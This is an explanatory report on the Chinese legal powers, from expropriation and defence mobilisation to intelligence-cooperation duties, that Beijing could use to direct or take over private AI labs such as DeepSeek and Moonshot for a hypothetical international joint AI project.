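# China's legal instruments for directing and taking over private technology firms

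## Who owns and oversees China's AI labs, and what a joint project would need from them

China's government, and the Communist Party that directs it, have many ways to steer a private technology company and several ways to take one over. Statutes allow the state to expropriate property (take it permanently) or requisition it (use it temporarily, then return it). Regulators can halt a product, a stock-market listing or a sale to a foreign buyer. State funds buy small stakes with special rights attached, party committees operate inside firms, and border officers can stop an executive from leaving the country. Different bodies hold these instruments, most of which predate the idea that an AI model might be a strategic asset.

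China's legal powers to direct and take over private technology firms matter to AI governance because of a recurring proposal that states develop the most advanced AI together, in a joint project to which each would contribute its AI labs, staff, models or computing power. China would be an obvious contributor, since its best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Whether Beijing could simply order its labs to join, where a democracy would have to bargain, depends first on who may give such an order and who owns the labs.

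### Party, cabinet and ministries

The Communist Party is not a state organ, but it ranks above all of them. Its Politburo, and within that a small Standing Committee under Xi Jinping, decides policy. The State Council, which is the cabinet, carries out policy through its ministries and commissions. Almost all ministers are party members, and party discipline binds them regardless of the law. The party also runs central commissions on subjects that involve several ministries, such as cybersecurity. The legislature, the National People's Congress, formally makes the statutes, but Article 3 of its *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) puts legislation under the party's leadership.

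Four central agencies matter most to an AI lab. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and houses the office that reviews foreign investments on security grounds. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls foreign trade, including technology exports. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services and data, and AI chatbots need its clearance before they reach the public. The CAC is also the office of a party commission, so its instructions carry the party's authority as well as the state's. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) oversees share offerings. Chinese regulators in practice treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one, and a company must get the CSRC's approval first (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*). This requirement gives the CSRC considerable leverage over the labs because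 they spend capital so quickly.

### What gives an instruction its force

China's amended Legislation Law, which sets a strict ranking of legal acts, took effect on 15 March 2023, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a post on a site that follows the legislature. Statutes rank just below the constitution, and only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee may pass them. Under Article 11, only statutes may govern certain subjects, including the expropriation and requisition of non-state property and compulsory measures that restrict personal freedom. A ministry therefore cannot give itself the power to seize a company, and ordinarily neither can the State Council.

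The reservation is weaker than it looks, at least for property. Under Article 12, the legislature may authorise the State Council to regulate part of a reserved subject before a statute is passed, by default for no more than five years, though not to restrict personal freedom. A new statute normally goes through three readings, which NPC Observer says take six to fourteen months, but in an emergency the Standing Committee can vote after considering a bill at a single meeting. Because the leadership controls the legislature, the need for a statute probably delays and publicises its actions more than it prevents them. NPC Observer notes that a few statutes have names such as "regulations" or "measures", which more often belong to lesser acts, so identifying a statute requires checking which body adopted the text.

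The State Council adopts administrative regulations, and the premier promulgates them by signing a State Council order. These regulations may implement a statute or deal with matters within the State Council's own constitutional powers. The chair of the Central Military Commission can also sign a regulation on the development of national defence, and Beijing could conceivably choose that form if it came to treat frontier AI as a defence matter.

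Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, often titled "measures". Article 91 of the Legislation Law forbids them to use a rule to reduce anyone's rights, add to anyone's duties or enlarge their own powers, unless they have grounds in a statute or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. So the CAC could not by itself create a duty to hand over model weights. It might be able to with the backing of a State Council decision, which needs no vote in the legislature, as long as the duty stopped short of expropriation or requisition.

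Rules from different ministries rank equally. When a subject falls under the authority of two or more ministries, they must issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. If their rules conflict, the State Council decides. A joint project would involve investment, exports, data and listings, so no single agency could arrange it. The decision would almost certainly have to come from the State Council or the party leadership above it.

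A company that objects to a rule has little recourse against the rule itself, even when it can sue over a particular decision. The State Council may change or annul a ministry's rule, and the Standing Committee may annul a State Council regulation. Article 108, which lists the bodies with such powers, does not include any court. A company may write to the Standing Committee to recommend that it review a State Council regulation. The committee's staff must then look into it and give the company feedback, which they may choose to publish.

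Officials also give firms informal guidance, meaning instructions delivered in meetings or by telephone without a published legal act. It has no place in the ranking, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but the same officials will go on to decide on the firm's licences, subsidies or listing. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) reports that officials have used such guidance, alongside tax breaks and purchasing mandates for domestic chips, to move state-linked cloud companies and data centres away from Nvidia's. If Beijing relied on informal guidance for a joint project, a foreign partner would have no text to read or to hold Beijing to.

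### The labs and their owners

China's private AI labs are owned and controlled in very different ways. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the largest backer of DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June 2026 and kept control of the firm.

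Most start-ups instead set up an offshore holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, sold shares in it to foreign funds, and used it to control the Chinese business through shares or contracts. Lawyers call this a red-chip structure. If the holding company has control through contracts, the Chinese business is called a variable interest entity, or VIE. MiniMax went public in Hong Kong with a Cayman VIE structure, according to Caixin Global's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026).

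The offshore group is shrinking, though, under pressure from the CSRC. StepFun, a Shanghai developer, has heavy backing from state capital, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*. It had dismantled its red-chip structure by May, Lv (2026) reported in *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion*. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, is partway through the same change. In mid-November the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Moonshot planned to wind up its Cayman parent and have investors put their money into the onshore company instead. Any classification of the labs by legal seat is therefore likely to go out of date quickly.

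| Lab | Who owns or controls it | Legal seat and listing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng; minority investors since June | Onshore; unlisted, aiming for Shanghai |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Founder Yang Zhilin, venture funds, Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, China Mobile | Moving onshore from the Cayman Islands; has filed in Hong Kong |
| StepFun | State capital, industrial and other investors | Onshore by May; preparing a Hong Kong listing |
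| MiniMax | Founders, funds and public shareholders | Cayman parent with a VIE; Hong Kong listing since January |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Founders, funds and public shareholders | Onshore; Hong Kong listing since January |
| Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent (Hunyuan), Baidu (Ernie) | The parent group's shareholders | Units of offshore-registered groups with listings in Hong Kong, and for Alibaba and Baidu also in New York |
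| ByteDance (Seed) | Founder, staff and global investment funds | Offshore parent; unlisted |
| Huawei (Pangu) | Employees, through the company's trade union | Onshore; unlisted |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A state-backed institute without shareholders | Onshore |

The rows overlap. Alibaba and Tencent run their own labs and also hold shares in Moonshot. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, is a Moonshot shareholder too, so the state is already an indirect owner of a "private" lab. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is the legal representative of its onshore company and one of its shareholders, according to company-register data in 格隆汇's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026). Being the legal representative allows him to sign for the company but does not give him the power to outvote its investors.

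Any route that involved paying the owners would be expensive. In September 2026 investors valued DeepSeek at around $74 billion, Z.ai at $66 billion and Moonshot at $50 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

### Six things a joint project might need

"Delivering a lab" could mean handing over control of the company, its people, its model weights and code, its computing power, its data, or permission to share any of these abroad. A joint project might need all six or only one or two. A legal instrument that secures one can fail to secure another, or even put it at risk.

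Corporate control is the power to appoint managers and set a company's direction. At DeepSeek, one man largely holds that power, so Beijing would need to persuade or displace him. At Moonshot, it would have to deal with many investors. Qwen is a unit of Alibaba and has no shares of its own to take, so the state would have to act on the whole group, including its online shops and foreign shareholders, or order Alibaba to split the lab off. Control of a company brings only what the company owns and the right to instruct its employees.

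The researchers can resign, and a lab's next model depends on the team staying together, since its existing model weights contain only past work. Chinese labs already hire away one another's staff. Gordon cites reports that DeepSeek took outside money partly to keep researchers whom rivals were courting with stock options. Even a lawful change of owner might send those researchers to a competitor. An exit ban, an order that someone may not leave China, would keep them in the country but would not make them work well. If the joint project were based in Geneva or Singapore, it would instead need permission for them to travel. Yu writes that half of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, but many of them work in places where Beijing's orders have no force.

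Weights and code are easier to move. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Because the file can be copied, the state could order a lab to supply a copy without changing the lab's ownership or staff. Some models require no order because their weights are already public. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and describes it on the technical blog of Kimi, its product brand, as its most capable open-weight model. A joint project would still lack everything Moonshot did not publish, which in a typical lab includes the training code, the records of failed experiments and the models still in development. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. Officials who took over a lab could demand its unpublished material, but they would need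 its engineers to tell them what there was and how it worked.

Training or running a model of this size takes a lot of computing power. Kimi K3, the July predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and China Money Network reported that demand for it strained Moonshot's capacity. If a lab rents its machines from a cloud company, whoever takes over the lab gets the rental contract but doesn't own the chips.

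The state is in a much stronger position on computing power than on people or code, because it has been planning the supply for years. Yu calls this arrangement "infrastructural statecraft", in which governments plan energy, data centres, chips and talent training, and firms compete on that base. The official slogan is "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Under a national programme that began in 2022, clusters of data centres have gone up in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. Beijing could assign state-linked capacity there to a joint project without changing the ownership of any lab. According to Yu, however, imported chips still dominate the high end, so part of the supply depends on foreign governments and manufacturers.

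A lab's data consists of its training material and the records of what its users type. Some of it belongs to publishers or other companies that licensed it for a stated use, and China's personal-information law protects the users' records. A new owner inherits those obligations. Control of the company would therefore give a joint project physical access to the data, but it would still be unclear what the project could lawfully do with it.

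No founder or shareholder can grant the last item, permission to share abroad. Even a lab that the state funds and directs, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, would need clearance from MOFCOM to send controlled technology to a foreign partner, and from the CAC to send certain kinds of data. An export licence does not oblige a lab to export, so a contribution that included unpublished work would take at least two decisions, one that commits the lab to share the material and one that allows it to leave the country. Published weights are already available abroad, and in September Moonshot was discussing terms with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for hosting Kimi on their American clouds.

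## Expropriation, requisition and compensation in Chinese law

The most direct way for Beijing to commit a lab to a joint project would be to take it from its owners. Chinese law allows the state to expropriate property permanently (*zhengshou*) or requisition it temporarily (*zhengyong*). The state owes compensation in both cases, but not for confiscation, which courts impose as a punishment for crime. Legislators wrote most of these provisions with farmland, houses and vehicles in mind, and it is far from clear that the state could use them to take over an AI lab.

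### What the state may take and what it must pay

Article 13 of the constitution lets the state expropriate or requisition citizens' private property "in the public interest and in accordance with the law" and pay compensation (translation from *How the Private Sector Promotion Law Reshaped China's Property Rights Protection Framework*, 2025). The article sets no standard for the amount. Officials cannot rely on the constitution alone, because the Legislation Law requires such takings to be governed by statute. Several statutes and one State Council regulation supply more detail.

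| Provision | Property it covers | Purpose it requires | What the state must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Art. 13 | Citizens' private property | Public interest | Compensation, with no stated standard |
| Civil Code, Art. 117 | Immovable and movable property | Public interest | Fair and reasonable compensation |
| Civil Code, Art. 243 | Collectively owned land, houses and other immovables | Public interest | For land, a fixed list of payments; for buildings, compensation under other laws |
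| Civil Code, Art. 245 (requisition only) | Immovable and movable property | Emergencies such as disaster relief or epidemic control | Return of the property, and compensation for its use, damage or loss |
| Foreign Investment Law, Art. 20 | Foreign investors' investments | Public interest, in special circumstances | Prompt, fair and reasonable compensation |
| Implementing Regulations of that law, Art. 21 (expropriation only) | Foreign investors' investments | Public interest, without discrimination | Market value, promptly |
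| Private Economy Promotion Law | Property of private businesses | Public interest | Fair and reasonable compensation |

Article 117 of the Civil Code and the two articles in the code's book on property require officials to stay within the powers and procedures set by other laws. China Daily's *Civil Code of the People’s Republic of China* (2020) gives Article 117 in English, and China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020) contains the other two. For urban houses, a 2011 State Council regulation sets detailed procedures. It lists the purposes that count as public interest, starting with national defence and foreign affairs, lets the owners choose the appraiser, and forbids the government to pay less than the market price of similar property on the day it announces the expropriation. China has no comparable rules for taking a company.

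On paper, Chinese law protects foreign investors from expropriation better than it protects Chinese owners. Under the Foreign Investment Law, the state does not expropriate foreign investments except in special circumstances. The law's regulations entitle investors to compensation at market value and allow them to request administrative review or sue. Chinese owners are entitled to "fair and reasonable" compensation, which officials may or may not interpret as the market price.

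The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, did little to close this gap. It repeats that officials taking property must act within their statutory powers, follow statutory conditions and procedures, and pay fair compensation. NPC Observer's *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (2025) reports that Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School found little new in the first draft. According to its summary of the commentary, the final law lacks concrete measures to hold the government to its obligations.

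### Shares, trade secrets and model weights

Article 117 of the Civil Code, which lets the state take property, mentions only immovables and movables, so its natural reading excludes a lab's most valuable assets: shares, trade secrets and data. The code deals with these assets separately. Article 123 protects trade secrets as intellectual property, Article 125 protects shareholdings, and Article 127 leaves data to other laws. Article 115 defines "things" as immovable and movable property, and counts rights as things only where a law provides for it.

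The constitution's term "private property" is probably wider and includes shares, but that would mean only that the legislature can permit the expropriation of shares, not that it has done so.

The Foreign Investment Law comes closer to providing for the expropriation of shares, because it defines foreign investment to include shares in a Chinese company. Article 20 therefore allows for the possibility that the state will expropriate a foreign fund's shares, though again only as other laws provide. This makes the legal case for taking a foreign fund's shares a little clearer than the case for taking a Chinese founder's.

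Model weights are even harder to classify. They are stored on disks, which are movable property, so officials with the power to expropriate a disk could take the copy of the weights on it. They might still have no right to run the model or pass it to foreign engineers, since owning a disk does not mean owning the secrets stored on it. A lab with foreign shareholders could also object under Article 22 of the Foreign Investment Law, which forbids officials to use administrative means to force a transfer of technology. The ban protects even companies that are only partly foreign-owned.

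In a national emergency, or where the public interest requires it, China's patent office can grant a compulsory licence, which allows someone else to use an invention without the owner's consent in return for a royalty. However, a licence does not give access to anything the patent has not already disclosed, and labs generally keep their weights and training methods secret instead of patenting them. Most compulsory licences must also mainly serve the domestic market, which would be awkward for an international project.

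### Requisition after a mobilisation order

China's defence mobilisation law gives the state much broader access to a lab's equipment. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reported that the legislature's Standing Committee adopted the first revision of the law since 2010 on 28 August 2026, effective 1 October. Mobilisation means converting economic and social strength into defence capability in response to a threat.

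The revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, which appears in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), adds threats to "development interests" to the grounds for mobilisation, which were previously threats to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security. *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, takes the new term to cover overseas interests, economic growth and technology supply chains. If that reading is right, Beijing could try to justify a partial mobilisation by citing a foreign chip embargo, even without any fighting.

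Normally, the State Council and the Central Military Commission propose a general or partial mobilisation, the Standing Committee decides, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat demands an immediate response, the two bodies may take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, argues that the revision in effect removes state bodies from the decision and leaves it to the party and Xi Jinping. The law still requires the Standing Committee's vote, but it is hard to imagine the committee refusing.

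After such an order, local governments can requisition civilian property if reserves cannot meet the need in time. NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), the April draft of the revision, defines this property as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organisations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. That definition includes data centres, and because it covers property in use as well as property owned, it would also cover chips that a lab rents from a cloud company. The draft exempts household necessities, homes and the essentials of welfare institutions, but not computing equipment.

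Under the draft, the armed forces, the armed police or the militia state what they need, and a government at county level or above organises the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a receipt. The government may have the property modified for military use. Afterwards it must restore the property's original function and return it, and pay fair and reasonable compensation for anything lost or beyond repair and for direct economic losses. A lab that lost its cluster for six months could probably claim for worn-out machines, but probably not for market share lost to rivals. A company that refused would be compelled to comply and could be fined.

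The draft law's chapter on civilian resources covered only requisition, but the chapter's title in the final law also includes expropriation. The National Defense Law has allowed both for mobilisation since 2009, so the change is smaller than it seems. It does mean that Beijing could keep a data centre permanently. In November, mobilisation officials in a district of Nanjing told local businesses that the state may expropriate or requisition vehicles, premises and equipment, according to 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026). These examples are all physical, however, and do not suggest that a mobilisation order would transfer a company's shares.

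Data and software come under separate duties. Article 47 requires organisations with military research or production tasks to keep reserves of technology, data and software, and to form teams of specialists. Once mobilisation begins, Article 49 obliges their suppliers to serve them first. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* concludes from similar articles in the draft that the legal system treats models such as Kimi K3 as mobilisable assets. That seems right about access. A lab that supplied a defence manufacturer would have to fill the manufacturer's orders before those of other customers, but would keep its ownership and its secrets.

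Mobilisation could also reach a lab's staff. The draft makes men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 liable for defence service, which means supporting military operations, dealing with war damage or helping to keep order. Specialists with rare skills may have to serve at any age. Citizens who work at the United Nations or other intergovernmental organisations are exempt if a treaty that China has joined provides for it. If a joint project took the form of such an organisation, its founding treaty could protect Chinese researchers from a call-up.

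Some duties apply in peacetime. The state surveys the country's mobilisation potential, and the revision adds a legal duty for those surveyed to supply the information, according to the military scholar Xu Kui, interviewed in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026). The government could therefore learn what computing power each lab has well before needing it. The draft also allows the armed forces to requisition property for exercises and training, under rules set by the State Council and the Central Military Commission.

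The law is expected to cover foreign companies in China, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site relaying the Japanese agency Kyodo. Kwiatkowski, in *China’s New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, advises these companies to reduce their exposure before any order comes, and notes that Russia put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management" in 2023. The Chinese draft does not name such a power, but it allows controls on whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks. It also allows "other special measures", which officials might interpret broadly enough to include running a company.

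The law's purpose is the larger obstacle to a joint project, because mobilisation serves China's own defence and the draft lets only China's armed forces request property. If the Chinese government used the law to pool a data centre with other countries, some of them military rivals, it would have to explain how this strengthened China's defence.

Emergency law has a similar limitation. The Emergency Response Law, as revised in 2024, lets governments at county level and above requisition equipment, facilities, sites and vehicles to deal with natural disasters, accidents, public health crises or threats to public order. They must return the property once they have finished using it or the emergency response has ended. Officials might therefore be able to requisition a data centre to contain the damage from a serious AI accident, but not to carry out years of joint research. New disaster legislation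 is unlikely to change this, since the August draft in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国自然灾害防治法（草案征求意见稿）* (2026) covers only disasters with natural causes.

### Challenging a taking in Chinese courts

An owner who objects to an expropriation, a requisition or the compensation can ask for administrative reconsideration, usually within 60 days. A higher or supervising government generally reviews local decisions, but a central ministry reviews its own. An owner who loses before a ministry may then sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. Owners can also go straight to court, normally within six months. Courts can annul an unlawful decision and correct a miscalculated amount, but a suit does not ordinarily stop the government from going ahead.

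These remedies are weakest in the cases that matter most to a joint project. Chinese law offers no practical way to sue the State Council over its own decisions, and the taking of a leading AI lab would probably be one of them. The Administrative Litigation Law also bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. The government could argue that a taking under a mobilisation order, or one that carried out an international agreement, was such an act. Owners might then be able to contest only the amount of compensation, before judges who work under party leadership.

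### Claims under investment treaties

Some foreign investors can bring claims outside China under investment treaties. In these treaties, two governments promise to protect each other's investors and often let them take disputes to independent arbitrators. China's treaties from the 1980s and early 1990s typically allow arbitration only for a dispute "involving the amount of compensation" for expropriation. A case about phosphate mines shows how narrow that provision can be.

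The Singaporean company AsiaPhos and its subsidiary Norwest had invested in three mines in Sichuan. They alleged that the government had expropriated all three by ordering them out of two and not renewing their licences for the third. UNCTAD's *AsiaPhos and Norwest v. China* puts the claim at $170 million. The dispute arose from a ban on mining in and around a nature reserve and the national panda park, according to IISD's *ICSID tribunal upholds China’s jurisdictional objection*. The companies relied on the 1985 treaty between China and Singapore.

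In February 2023 the tribunal declined to hear the case. It held that China had agreed to arbitrate only how much it owed for an expropriation, not whether one had taken place, as Daily Jus' *Fork in the road at a crossroads* (2025) explains. A dissenting opinion, published in ICSID's case papers (*AsiaPhos Limited and Norwest Chemicals Pte Limited v. People's Republic of China*), cited several dictionaries to support a broader reading of the word "involving". The companies appealed in Switzerland and lost. They later agreed to pay about S$1.54 million to settle China's legal costs, TipRanks' *AsiaPhos Limited Settles Arbitration Dispute* reported.

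Treaties with such clauses can require an investor to go to a Chinese court for a ruling that the state expropriated something, but going to court can forfeit the right to arbitrate the amount of compensation. Partly for this reason, other tribunals have read similar wording more broadly. Pang (2023) notes that Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction in 2016 in a case that the Macau company Sanum brought against Laos under the China-Laos treaty. The law firm Mallesons contrasts such decisions with a ruling on a Chinese company's claim against Mongolia, in which the arbitrators took the same narrow view as in AsiaPhos. An investor covered by one of these treaties therefore cannot know in advance whether arbitrators will hear the whole claim.

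Whether investors in an AI lab could go to arbitration would depend largely on how openly Beijing acted. If it announced an expropriation and offered a price, even a narrow arbitration clause should let them dispute the amount. If officials instead pressed the founder to sell, or withheld a licence until the owners gave in, investors would first have to prove that this was expropriation, a question the AsiaPhos tribunal refused to consider.

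Many of China's later investment treaties, such as the one it signed with Germany in 2003, allow arbitration of investment disputes in general. The United States has no investment treaty with China; negotiations began in 2008 but stalled in 2017. An American fund might gain protection by investing through a company in a country that has one with China, though arbitrators tend to reject claims from investors who restructure their holdings once a dispute is foreseeable.

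### A lab worth 100 billion yuan

Suppose investors valued a Chinese lab at 100 billion yuan in its latest funding round, and foreigners own 40% of it. The lab is an onshore company whose shareholders hold their shares directly. If the foreigners held shares in a Cayman parent instead, it would be unclear what they owned in China. The State Council wants a state company to own the whole lab and contribute it to a joint project.

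| Shareholder | Stake | Value at latest price | Standard of compensation | Arbitration outside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 35% | 35 billion yuan | Fair and reasonable (Private Economy Promotion Law) | No |
| Chinese venture funds | 25% | 25 billion yuan | Fair and reasonable (same law) | No |
| American fund | 25% | 25 billion yuan | Market value (Foreign Investment Law and its regulations) | No |
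| German fund | 15% | 15 billion yuan | Market value (same rules, and the 2003 treaty) | Yes |

The government would first need a public purpose. This would probably be easy to find, since the housing regulation counts defence and foreign affairs as public interests, and a court would be unlikely to define the public interest more narrowly for a national AI project.

The order to hand over the shares has no clear legal basis. The laws in the table set rules for the state's conduct and the compensation it should pay when it expropriates property, but none authorises a particular body to transfer a healthy technology company's shares to the state. The laws under which regulators have taken over failing financial groups do not apply to an AI lab. The company registry has procedures for recording a forced change of owner, because courts transfer the shares of debtors and convicted criminals,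 but it would have no lawful expropriation decision to record.

Beijing could fill the gap by passing an emergency statute or by authorising the State Council to regulate the matter. In either case, the lab's staff and investors would know what was coming.

That warning could affect the price. If leading researchers resigned when they heard of the plan, and an appraiser then valued the lab at 60 billion yuan, the American fund's stake would fall from 25 billion yuan to 15 billion. The Foreign Investment Law's regulations require compensation at market value but do not specify the valuation date. The German treaty uses the value just before the expropriation took place or the threat of it became public, whichever came earlier. The German fund could therefore claim 15 billion yuan instead of the 9 billion its stake would be worth at the later valuation.

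Even the figure of 100 billion is open to dispute. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid before the founder if the company is sold. Multiplying the latest share price by the number of shares ignores this priority and tends to overstate the value of the founder's stake. Chinese law has no rule for dividing compensation between classes of shares in an expropriation.

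The state could avoid the problem of taking shares by expropriating the lab's servers and buildings under the ordinary rules for movable and immovable property, if it found a statute that covered its purpose. It would then compensate the company, and the shareholders would still own a business with its contracts, trade secrets and staff.

A purchase would not require a new statute. The founder and the Chinese funds together own 60% of the company, which would cost 60 billion yuan at the latest price. A 60% stake is normally enough to appoint the board, but not to reach the two-thirds vote that China's Company Law requires for a merger or a change to the company's charter. The foreign funds could keep their shares. Even if officials had pressed the Chinese owners to sell, there would be no expropriation decision for anyone to challenge.

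## Duties to cooperate with intelligence and security agencies

Several security laws oblige Chinese companies and citizens to help state agencies, usually in secret, without any change of owner. The best known is the National Intelligence Law, which obliges people to assist intelligence work. Its text does not require companies to obey every government demand, although critics of the telecoms company Huawei and of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, often cite it as proof that they must. A company that relied on the text to refuse a demand might still fail. The law is also difficult to apply to a joint project to develop AI with other countries, because such a project is not obviously intelligence work.

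### What the National Intelligence Law requires

China had no public statute on its intelligence services until the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) took effect on 28 June 2017. The law covers the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence.

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law imposes a general duty on organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translated in Tanner 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). They must also keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets an agency demand whatever particular support, assistance and cooperation it needs. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations,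 but gives no examples of demands that would breach those conditions.

Under Article 16, officers with approval and the right documents may also enter restricted places, question people, and examine or obtain files, materials and items. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, and set up their own equipment there if necessary. When the task is over, they must return the property, pay for its use and compensate for any loss.

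Under Article 28, a person who "obstructs" intelligence work may face discipline from an employer, a warning, or up to 15 days in detention, and may be prosecuted if the conduct amounts to a crime. Article 29 provides similar penalties for leaking secrets about intelligence work. Neither article allows officials to fine a company or close it.

Officers who visited an AI lab could therefore ask for its training records under Article 16 and tell its engineers to explain them under Article 14. An engineer who talked about the visit would risk detention.

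### Matching duties in other security laws

Five other statutes contain similar duties. They differ mainly in whom they cover and in what happens to those who refuse.

| Law | Who must help | With what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Any organisation or citizen | Necessary support for intelligence work | For obstruction: a warning or up to 15 days' detention |
| National Security Law (2015) | Citizens and organisations | Necessary support for police, state security and military bodies | Only as other laws provide |
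| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Citizens and organisations | Truthful information and data about suspected spying | For withholding data: fines under the Data Security Law. For deliberate obstruction: up to 10 days' detention |
| Counter-Terrorism Law (2015) | Telecoms operators and internet service providers | Technical interfaces, decryption and other technical help | Fines from 200,000 yuan; in serious cases up to 15 days' detention for managers |
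| Data Security Law (2021) | Organisations and individuals | Data that police or state security lawfully demand | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; managers 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Network operators | Technical support for protecting national security and investigating crime | An order to comply, then the same fines as in the Data Security Law |

The National Security Law is the most general of these laws. Article 1 lists defending the political system among the law's purposes, so "national security" extends well beyond war and spying (DigiChina, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2015).

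The Cybersecurity Law is the easiest to apply to an AI lab. Its amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). They also renumbered provisions, so those that Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024) cites as Articles 28 and 69 are now in Articles 30 and 70. Article 30 requires network operators to give police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance", in the translation by CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The law defines network operators as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, which would include any lab with an online chatbot. A new article on AI provides for state support for research, training data and computing power but does not oblige labs to contribute anything. Regulators used a separate power, cybersecurity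 review, against the ride-hailing company Didi.

Article 70 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) penalises refusal to give technical support, with a maximum fine for companies of 500,000 yuan (about $74,000). That would matter little to a company the size of Moonshot, which has much more to fear from offending the officials who will decide on its stock-market listing.

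### The dispute over whether the laws compel companies

The Intelligence Law resembles the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law in structure, but Tanner, a specialist on Chinese law enforcement, calls it a shift from defence to offence. The older law was mainly defensive and required people to help the state stop foreign spies, while the Intelligence Law obliges them to help China's own services gather intelligence. Tanner adds that earlier laws had already granted powers similar to those in the Intelligence Law to enter premises, examine records and requisition equipment.

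American officials read the law similarly. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a US counter-intelligence bulletin published by ODNI in June 2023, warns that the law creates "affirmative" responsibilities and may force Chinese employees of American firms to help the intelligence services. The bulletin sometimes describes the statutes loosely. It says the Cybersecurity Law requires data stored in China to be accessible to the intelligence services, but Article 30 requires only technical support for lawful security work and criminal investigations. ODNI tells readers not to rely on the bulletin for legal analysis.

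The Cipher Brief's 2024 opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* argues that Huawei and TikTok would break Chinese law if they refused the intelligence services' demands. It omits Article 14's conditions that the agency must be acting lawfully and the support must be necessary.

Analysts also disagree about whether the duty was meant to cover companies. A May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those who had to help, but the final version lists only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner treats the deletion as a concession, though he doubts that it gives foreign businesses much relief. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from Sweden's national China centre, concludes instead that the drafters chose a general word so that no type of organisation could escape the duty. Carlsson is probably right, since Chinese statutes routinely use "organisations" to include companies.

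Huawei had a strong commercial interest in showing that it could refuse. In May 2018 two lawyers from the Beijing firm Zhong Lun signed a declaration for Huawei, submitted to the US telecoms regulator, arguing that Chinese authorities could not compel the company to install backdoors (hidden means of access), eavesdropping facilities or spyware in the equipment it made or sold. Huawei then hired the London firm Clifford Chance to review their work. Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reports that the review generally agreed with Zhong Lun. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on the application of Chinese law, although Huawei's publicity in Poland called it one. Sinopsis also questions Zhong Lun's independence, because the firm's managing partner was deputy secretary of its party organisation.

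Beijing has only partly supported Huawei's position. In March 2019 the Financial Times quoted Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, who accepted that organisations and citizens had to assist national intelligence work but said in defence that China asks its companies to obey local laws when they operate abroad. A foreign ministry spokesperson also said that Chinese institutions do not require backdoors, but neither statement would protect a lab inside China.

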